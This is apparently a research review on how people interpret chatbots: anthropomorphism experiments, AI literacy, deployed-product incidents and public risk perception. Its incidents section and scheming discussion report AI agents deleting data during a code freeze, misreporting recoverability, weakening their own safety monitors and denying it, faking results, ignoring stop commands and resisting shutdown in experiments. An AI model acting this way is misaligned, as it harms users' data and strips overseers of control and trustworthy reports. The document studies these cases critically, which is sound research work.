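*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect. 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to use either many humanlike behaviours, such as first-person language and references to feelings and relationships, or few. People rated the more humanlike version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other version 3.25. Those who talked to the more humanlike version also described the chatbot, in their own words,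 in language that better fitted a person. Both experiments changed several cues at once, so neither isolates the effect of the word "I".

A human name may have little effect on how humanlike a chatbot seems unless its wording is humanlike too. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs, ranging from "David", with a photograph and a conversational style, to "bot#15789", with a picture of a computer and a procedural style. The design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found the chatbot, and writing style mattered most.

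Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separated warmth from competence in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. Their 115 participants, mostly of student age, talked to versions of Gemini 2.0 whose instructions set two traits at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The traits were warmth and competence for about half the participants, and two kinds of empathy for the rest.

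| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness (1–7 scale) | Change in trust (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.3 |
| Recognising the user's feelings | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Appearing to share the user's feelings | +0.5 | not significant |

Trust depended mostly on competence, which makes sense because a chatbot instructed to be barely competent gives worse answers. This may also explain why Alex's name and emoji did so little for trust, since they didn't make Alex seem more competent. But each of Kadambi's participants saw all nine combinations of two traits, so the contrasts were easy to notice, and people may have rated what they thought the researchers were varying.

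Expressions of self-reflection may suggest consciousness more strongly than a name does. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people read samples of chatbot conversation and judged how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. They judged consciousness more likely when the text showed more self-reflection and emotion, and less likely when it showed more knowledge. A reasoning panel with lines such as "wait, let me reconsider" also shows self-reflection, so it might have the same effect, but the study didn't test panels.

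None of these experiments varied voice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that a spoken or embodied AI may bring out stronger reactions than text.

Questionnaire ratings of consciousness also need careful interpretation. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 75% then rated it as conscious or somewhat conscious, far more than the 17% of Americans who said in the AIMS survey that sentient AI exists. But when participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 23% the speed of the replies.

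Some people may have used "conscious" to mean alert or responsive. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) makes the related point that the same sentence about a conscious chatbot can express a real belief or only a willingness to say so. But the open-ended question was about seeming human, so people who thought the chatbot was conscious may not have mentioned it.

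### Seeing a mind and taking its advice

To measure behaviour rather than self-reported ratings of minds and trust, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants play a game for real rewards, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. They did, however, write more to the humanlike version.

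The overall result may hide differences between countries. Humanlike design made Brazilian participants report more trust in AI, while some versions made Japanese participants report less. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people saw each version in each country, and they are again based on self-reports.

The companion video didn't change behaviour much either, though it had made people see more mind in LLMs. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked people to answer eight difficult factual questions with the help of Theta, the imaginary LLM that Kim and colleagues had used. People gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched, and the companion video had no detectable effect on how often they followed it.

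In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming examined the same question without trying to change anyone's beliefs. They recruited 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental states, and answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers and was correct about 62% of the time. When it contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

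People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence, such as memory and planning, took its advice more often. People who credited it with more experience, such as happiness and fear, took it slightly less often. The researchers found strong evidence that people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not follow its advice more, yet these people reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). With only a survey, the researchers would have found the link between perceived consciousness and trust that many critics worry about.

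The study shows which people take advice, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone's belief changed. Someone who already respects ChatGPT's knowledge may both rate its intelligence highly and follow its advice. Feelings also had no bearing on the task. A person who thinks a chatbot can feel may not trust it more about the population of Colombia, but might well listen to it about a divorce.

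Colombatto and colleagues also asked what kinds of AI people used. Those who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious. Frequent use of ordinary chatbots made no detectable difference, although their earlier survey had found that frequent users of tools like ChatGPT saw more consciousness in it. The companion persona may matter more than how often people use AI, though here too the belief may have come before the use.

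### Does knowing how it works help?

AI literacy is the effort to teach the public how AI systems work and where they fail. Much of it rests on the hope that people see minds in chatbots because they don't know how chatbots work, and that teaching them will help. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU. Ethics and Technology, names Olivia Guest and colleagues as the strongest advocates of AI literacy, but argues against relying on it. The post recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, a simple therapist program, in the 1960s. She knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. On this view, people become attached to chatbots because of what they want, and knowing how chatbots work doesn't remove that desire.

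*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reason for doubt. It compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to a face in the clouds, which people keep seeing even though they know it isn't there. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found that users attributed beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledged had none.

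Similar doubts apply to rules that make chatbots remind users they're talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that reminders may do little for people who knowingly chose a chatbot and could distress those who are already isolated. In the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, all participants knew they were talking to an AI, and most still found it humanlike.

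The two sides are partly talking about different things. A lesson could correct people's beliefs about a chatbot, and they might still confide in it. It could also make them more careful with its answers without changing their view of its mind, which is closer to what the experiments have found.

The machine video is the most direct test of whether an explanation changes beliefs about minds, and it did not change them. But there was little to correct, because ratings of emotional capacities were already near the minimum and many of the cognitive capacities, such as "doing computations", are compatible with what the video explained. Someone can know that a model works by predicting tokens and still reasonably say that it remembers things.

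The machine video did change how people responded to Theta's answers, half of which contradicted themselves. Participants as a whole agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones, while those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. They had become more sensitive to contradictions, which are a real warning sign. But half of the contradictory answers were correct, so being warier of all of them would not by itself have made anyone more accurate.

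In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson. At a French middle school, 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs generate text, why they make mistakes, and how to check and improve their output. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

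| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggested prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using such a prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better marks. Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups tested may have differed before the workshop. The workshop combined explanation with practice at questioning answers, and practice alone might have produced the same results. The researchers didn't ask pupils whether they thought the chatbot had a mind.

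These results support teaching people how LLMs work, but more to make them careful than to stop them from seeing minds in LLMs. The results have little bearing on the 4TU argument, which is about attachment, because the participants were answering trivia or doing science homework. A proper test would teach some users of a companion app how it works, then track for several months what they believe about it and how much they confide in it.

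Understanding the mechanism doesn't necessarily make people more wary of LLMs in general, either. Chen and colleagues found that people who saw the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than people who saw no video (5.0 vs. 4.5 out of 7).

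## Incidents in deployed products and what was later established

Researchers who test people's beliefs about a chatbot usually know whether those beliefs are true, because they set the chatbot up. Users of commercial products must infer how they work from what they can see, and evidence that might prove them wrong emerges later, if at all. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 attracted enough attention that people looked for such evidence.

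### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a contentious question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's interface showed a web search for Musk's stance and then a search of X for his posts, along with a line about checking whether his views would "guide the answer". Grok answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk, according to The Verge's *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*. The Decoder (2025) reported similar searches for questions about abortion and US immigration.

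Users concluded that Grok was consulting Musk's opinions, and xAI confirmed this on July 15 in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company".

The reason for the searches was harder to work out from the panel. There was only moderate evidence that xAI hadn't told Grok to follow Musk. When Willison asked Grok for its standing instructions, the text it returned called for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk, but a model can misreport its instructions. Willison also changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", and Grok ran several searches and gave a long answer with a comparison table. When another user tried the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered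 "Palestine". These results are roughly what we would expect if a request for Grok's own opinion set off the searches. xAI then added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

People who suspected xAI of steering Grok's politics were right, although the searches for Musk's posts apparently had another cause. The New York Times tested Grok after successive changes to its instructions and found that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, as The Decoder reported.

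Outsiders still find it much easier to show that Grok has changed than to explain the change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. According to the paper, the data show the change, "not why" it happened.

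### Claude's bad month

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had gotten worse. One developer's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Some users accused Anthropic of degrading its models on purpose.

Anthropic found three faults behind a drop in Claude's quality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and grew worse from August 29, according to the notice quoted in Willison (2025). Anthropic had identified the causes by September 12, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

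The users were therefore right that something had gone wrong, and for a while they knew more about it than Anthropic did. The company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. They had at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

There is much less evidence for the accusation that Anthropic secretly degraded its models. In its report, quoted by Willison, Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and blamed the bugs alone. That denial is weak evidence by itself, because a company that had degraded its models on purpose would probably issue the same one. The list of specific faults, with dates and repairs, is stronger evidence because it explains the complaints without deliberate degradation. But outsiders can't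 inspect Anthropic's servers, and finding three bugs doesn't strictly rule out another cause.

Users also couldn't tell whether a bug had spoiled a particular answer. InfoQ reports that one fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. For most of the month, the share was much smaller. Suppose that 10% of Claude's answers disappoint people when everything works, and 50% do when a bug affects them. A bug that affects 1% of requests then accounts for about 5% of the disappointing answers, while one that affects 16% accounts for about 49%. So a developer who got a bad edit in mid-August and blamed a fault at Anthropic was probably wrong about that edit, even though there was a fault.

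### The Replit agent's confession

Coding agents are programs in which an LLM carries out programming tasks by itself, including running commands. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit. Nine days in, the agent deleted the app's database of business executives, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change.

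Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies online. Tom's Hardware printed the fullest version of what it called an admission, in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "destroyed all production data" (the data in the live app). In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin recounted the agent's claims about a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version.

| What the agent wrote | What other evidence showed |
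|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | True. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| A rollback was impossible | False. Lemkin tried one and it worked |
| It had destroyed every version of the database | False. Lemkin got the data back |
| It had "panicked" | Nobody has produced any evidence for this apart from the agent's own words |

Lemkin seems to have believed at first that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, so a quick look at the documentation would have cast doubt on the claim. The claim also misled at least one news outlet. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states as fact that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes", but reports a few lines later that Replit had backups.

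After recovering the data, Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its claim that recovery was impossible or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025). Other people called the claim a lie, although it made the damage look worse than it was, which a guilty party would have little reason to do. A simpler explanation is that the model generated a plausible account of a database disaster, in which the data is usually lost permanently. The agent's confession of panic may have the same origin, since people who destroy a database often panic and write about it afterwards.

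O'Brien and colleagues call this mistake "native explainability", though the stakes here were higher than in a question about a line of code. The agent's true statement about the deletion came in the same messages as its false ones, in the same contrite tone, so the only way to tell them apart was to check.

### Richard Dawkins and "Claudia"

On May 2, 2026, the website UnHerd published an essay by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins about his conversations with Claude, which he renamed Claudia. Olson (2026) writes in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* that Dawkins talked to it for three days and found its comments on his unpublished novel "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent". He asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, and when it said it didn't know, he replied, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are."

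That remark sounds certain, and Olson writes that Dawkins came away believing Claude was conscious. Rationale's *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* (2026) reads the essay as more tentative. *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, a set of university lecture slides, reconstructs the argument in steps:

1. If a machine holds up under a sufficiently rich interrogation, that weighs against denying that it is conscious.
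2. Claude holds up.
3. So anyone who still denies that it is conscious owes an account of what more it would take.

The first step is the weak one, because a model that has learned from human writing to play a thoughtful character would probably write subtle things about its own experience whether or not it had any. Few people who have used Claude recently would dispute the second step. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagreed with Dawkins in *Richard Dawkins' chatbot isn't conscious* (2026), whose full title also describes the chatbot as "just all talk". *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) treats Dawkins' essay as the work of a serious thinker making "thoughtful and instructive errors" outside his field.

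The third step is harder to dismiss. If no conversation can be evidence that Claude is conscious, none can be evidence that it isn't, so a critic who is sure it isn't needs another argument. Scientists have no agreed test that could settle the question. What Dawkins saw on his screen gave him little reason for his conclusion, though he may still be right.

### The agent that denied what it had done

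In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while working on ordinary coding tasks. One then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Most people learned of this from headlines, and a reader who sees that agents "disabled their own" monitors may well picture a machine trying to escape supervision. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the cause could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" and was building tests for such a tendency to evade monitoring.

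The OpenAI agent's denial looks more like a lie than anything the Replit agent wrote. The OpenAI agent was describing its own recent action, and the denial made the agent look better. But a model can also generate a false report of its work because reports of finished work usually contain assurances that everything is in order. OpenAI's engineers could establish what the agent had done and that its denial was false, but they could not say why it made the denial, even though they have far more information than any user, including the raw reasoning trace.

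### Whether researchers can infer intent from text

Researchers who study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues unwanted goals, have the same difficulty. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that the field was too quick to read intentions into what models write. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they stressed that they took the risk of scheming seriously.

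The field has been compared to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had counted how often she produced such pairs by chance. The researcher Herb Terrace later recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

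Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on AI scheming relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described its results in exaggerated terms. Their leading example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check what other hints the model received.

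In some experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the task. Researchers might describe this as resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a control that would be easy to run, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another is better. If the model wavered just as often about dessert, its wavering about shutdown would be poor evidence that it wanted to survive.

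Their standard for "deception" resembles Zhan and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to mislead somebody while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback doesn't meet this standard, because nobody has shown that the model represented the rollback as possible. The denial at OpenAI comes closer, since the agent had presumably processed a record of its own action shortly before, but someone would still have to show that the model was representing that fact when it wrote the denial.

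Another objection is about whose intentions they would be. Models can play many characters, and Summerfield and colleagues compare them to an actor playing a gangster on stage, whose performance doesn't reveal what he wants or how he will behave at home.

Some researchers who run these experiments accept the need for better controls but defend describing models in terms of beliefs and goals. They point out that people almost always deal with the same character, the default Assistant. If that character reliably behaves as though it has certain goals, those goals are worth describing and worrying about, whatever is true of the network underneath. These researchers also defend using single cases to refute a company's claim that its model always follows a rule. One well-documented violation refutes that claim, though it doesn't show how often violations happen.

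*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further and argues that the study of deception needs such language, because an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone. But it also explains why beliefs are harder to attribute to a language model than to a person or an animal. Changing the context easily alters what the model appears to believe, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to act it out. Both sides want experiments that could show whether a model has a given belief, and both admit that these are difficult to design.

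Much of the dispute in 2025 was about artificial scenarios, so one way to answer the critics was to look for scheming in ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 that included a screenshot or a link to a chatbot conversation. One LLM discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more described 698 separate incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or closer attention to them could explain some of the rise.

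These incidents happened outside the laboratory, so the objection that researchers scripted the behavior doesn't apply, though the objection about intent still does. About three quarters of the incidents got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility, and screenshots are easy to fake.

The evidence also varies widely between cases. In one, an agent went on deleting or archiving hundreds of emails after its user had repeatedly told it to stop. This could be checked in the inbox, whatever the agent wrote later. In another, listed under "power seeking", an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user challenged it. A third agent faked results and said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". In the last two cases, the evidence for the motive is the agent's own confession, the kind of evidence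 that proved unreliable in the Replit case.

In one screenshot of the reasoning panel from the collection, the model that summarises Claude's reasoning appears to decline to rewrite a passage because it contained hidden, encoded text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise the possibility that Claude was trying to deceive its summariser, but they could not verify that the screenshot was genuine. Even if it is genuine, the encoded text might have come from the user's prompt. It would still be a rare case in which a user could see from the panel that a second model had written the panel's text.

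### Why some conclusions held up

How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the belief were false:

Odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Users were right to be confident that Grok had searched for Musk's posts, because a logged search would hardly ever appear if Grok had not run one. Fluent remarks about inner experience are almost no evidence that a system has it, because a system without experience is about as likely to make them. Three days of such remarks add little more evidence than an hour would. The Replit agent's statement that a rollback was impossible was also almost no evidence that it was, unless the model had checked.

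Conclusions about what a system did held up much better than conclusions about why. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and dismiss an accurate report because the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Anthropic found bugs that confirmed the drop in quality users had complained about, so anyone who had told them they were imagining it was wrong. The Replit agent did delete the database, even though much of what it wrote about the deletion was false.

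Five famous cases can't show how often users' theories are correct. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that incident databases draw heavily on news stories, which favour events that are new, emotional or seriously harmful. A wiped database or a famous atheist who concludes that a chatbot has a mind is more newsworthy than a user's correct guess about a memory note. All five cases also involve unusual people: professional programmers, an investor with a large following, an eminent scientist, and the staff of an AI company. The Grok case became known only because xAI displayed the searches. If they had been hidden, users might have drawn the wrong conclusion, or none, and no one would have heard about it.

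*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% and evaded monitoring in about as many. At that rate, most users would see no such behavior in a typical week, but a company running thousands of sessions a day would have many cases to deal with. There is no comparable figure here for how well users interpret what agents do. To measure that, researchers would have to record what a random sample of users infer from a product before anyone knows the answer, then check those inferences against the company's records.

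## Whether these beliefs change the public's judgment of AI risk

Someone who misunderstands how a chatbot works may still judge the danger of AI accurately. The false belief may be irrelevant to the risk, or it may happen to bring their judgment closer to the one they would make if they understood the system. To show that folk theories distort the public's judgment, researchers need something to compare that judgment with.

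### The missing benchmark

Expert opinion is an obvious baseline for the public's judgment of AI risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters about 18 possible harms, from breaches of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and a larger share of them wanted AI development to slow down.

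Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it "indeterminate" whether voters were too alarmed or researchers too complacent, and point out that researchers may have reasons to play down risks they are helping to create. The researchers who responded were also a small, self-selected group from the 8,000 people the survey team had invited, all of whom had published at leading machine learning conferences. Publishing there shows skill at building AI, but not necessarily at forecasting its effects on society.

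Some experts have also moved closer to the voters' view. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. Cotra describes the science of that danger as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

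Even people with inside information are unsure how risky AI models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

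Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

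More access did not remove the uncertainty. For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

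High public concern is therefore not in itself evidence of error. These reviews also cover only one company's models in one summer, whereas survey questions tend to be about whether AI will harm the country or future generations. A person can accept that the July models were fairly safe and still worry a great deal about future AI.

Fortunately, nobody needs to know the true risk to detect distortion, because the comparison can be with the same person's judgment minus the mistake:

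Distortion = her judgment of the risk − the judgment she would make if she learned that her belief was false and nothing else changed

Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, partly because he thinks the reasoning panel shows a chatbot's private thoughts. When he learns that a second model writes the panel's text, he lowers his estimate to 15%. The false belief had distorted his judgment by 5 percentage points, whatever the real risk is. If he had kept his estimate at 20%, the false belief would not have distorted it.

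Researchers can't observe the same person's judgment with and without a belief at the same time, so they randomly give people different information and compare the groups' average judgments. But if a false belief makes half the public 10 points more worried and the other half 10 points less worried, the average distortion is zero, even though everyone's judgment has changed.

### The same facts in humanlike or neutral words

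Critics of humanlike language about AI often assume that it misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 US adults, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of news articles, press releases and similar material. Some read about LLMs and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The texts on each technology had a humanlike and a neutral version. For example, the humanlike LLM text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral one said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

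Another 97 of the 815 people read unedited articles about severe dangers from AI. The researchers wanted to know whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

They judged the results with Bayes factors, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect ÷ probability of the results if there is none

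A Bayes factor of 10 favours an effect, a factor of one tenth favours no effect, and a factor near 1 is inconclusive. The table gives the main results.

| Opinion about | Humanlike vs neutral, LLM texts | Humanlike vs neutral, both technologies | Before vs after the danger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans losing control of AI | Inconclusive | No effect favoured | Inconclusive |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | No effect favoured | No effect favoured | Less confident |
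| AI's overall impact on society | No effect favoured | No effect favoured | More negative |
| AI replacing human work | No effect favoured | No effect favoured | No effect favoured |
| The developer's responsibility for harm | No effect favoured | No effect favoured | No effect favoured |
| The AI's own responsibility for harm | Inconclusive | No effect favoured | Inconclusive |

Humanlike wording made little or no difference to most opinions. The weakest result concerns fear of losing control of AI, which matters most for chatbots because believing that a machine is scheming would most obviously increase that fear. Results from the LLM texts alone were inconclusive about whether humanlike wording affected it. The combined result relies on readers of texts about recommendation systems, and few people fear that those systems will take control.

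The danger text clearly made people more negative about AI's impact on society, but the evidence that it lowered their confidence in safety testing is weaker. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of the change may come from the questions. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of humanlike and neutral wording, because both groups answered the same questions.

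Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. People who had read the danger text used more humanlike language the second time. If that result holds up, fear may lead people to see more mind in a machine, as well as the other way around. But the evidence is thin. The paper calls a Bayes factor of 2.7 strong here, but describes one of 2.9 as weak elsewhere.

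### An assistant that switches itself on

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) varied the facts about an AI rather than the wording used to describe it. In four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant". Some read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently. In one example, a breeze cooled the room, and Corion switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed it.

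The researchers varied sentience in the same way. A sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and a non-sentient one felt nothing. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the last two combined them. Participants then rated whether AI in general might harm them, other Americans or future generations, and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

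| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised | No clear effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | Raised | Raised |
| 3 | 741 | Raised | No clear effect | No clear effect | Lowered |
| 4 | 1,451 | Raised | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

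Autonomy slightly raised perceived harm every time the researchers tested it. In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but raised perceived harm from AI by only about half a point on a 7-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Based on the published statistics, the effect was about 0.24 standard deviations in the third experiment and 0.11 in the fourth, which had the most participants and so gave the most precise estimate.

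Sentience had a less stable effect than autonomy. In the second experiment, it raised perceived harm about as much as autonomy had in the first, but it no longer did so in the later experiments, which specified whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that Corion had feelings may have assumed it was independent too. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points, though the description didn't mention autonomy. The researchers also mention that ChatGPT had changed news coverage by the time of the third experiment.

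Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in Corion and think that AIs deserve moral consideration. A belief that chatbots have feelings may therefore produce more sympathy than fear. In the AIMS survey, 17% of Americans said that sentient AI already exists, but this false belief has not necessarily frightened them.

The story may have limited participants' fear. Before rating anything, they all read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. An autonomous AI that reads about the weather and is mistreated by its boss isn't very menacing. The effect might have been larger if Corion had lied to its boss.

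### Why new facts did more than new words

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A folk theory can affect someone's judgment of risk only if she holds it, and there is little sign that the humanlike wording gave readers a new theory. When people who had read about LLMs described the chatbot conversation, the evidence strongly favoured no difference between the two versions in how much humanlike language they used. Since the wording apparently didn't change how they talked about chatbots, the study provides little evidence about how their fears would change if their picture of a chatbot did. People who read about Corion, by contrast, plainly accepted what they read.

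Both versions of the LLM text also contained the same worrying information, including that nobody fully understands these systems. That is a reason for concern whether the text uses the word "think" or "mechanisms". In the Corion experiments, the two groups read contradictory claims about what the machine could do, and a machine that nobody can keep switched off gives people a better reason to worry than a humanlike verb does.

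Readers also had prior opinions about LLMs but none about Corion, which probably made it easier for a few pages of text to change their beliefs about Corion. It also gave them less reason to apply what they had learned to AI in general, which may be why a huge change in one belief produced such a small change in concern.

A chatbot's interface provides both kinds of information. A name and a warm tone resemble a change of wording. A list of commands that an agent has run, or a panel with a line such as "I should check whether they are monitoring me", looks like a report of fact. If the Corion results apply here, such apparent facts should affect people's fears more than the name and tone do. No one has shown this, but it would be reasonable to test it first.

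### From worry to support for regulation

People who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want it restrained. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 US adults in mid-2023. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and compared people who were alike in trust, age, education and other characteristics.

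| Difference in support, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation more of | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | no clear difference |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

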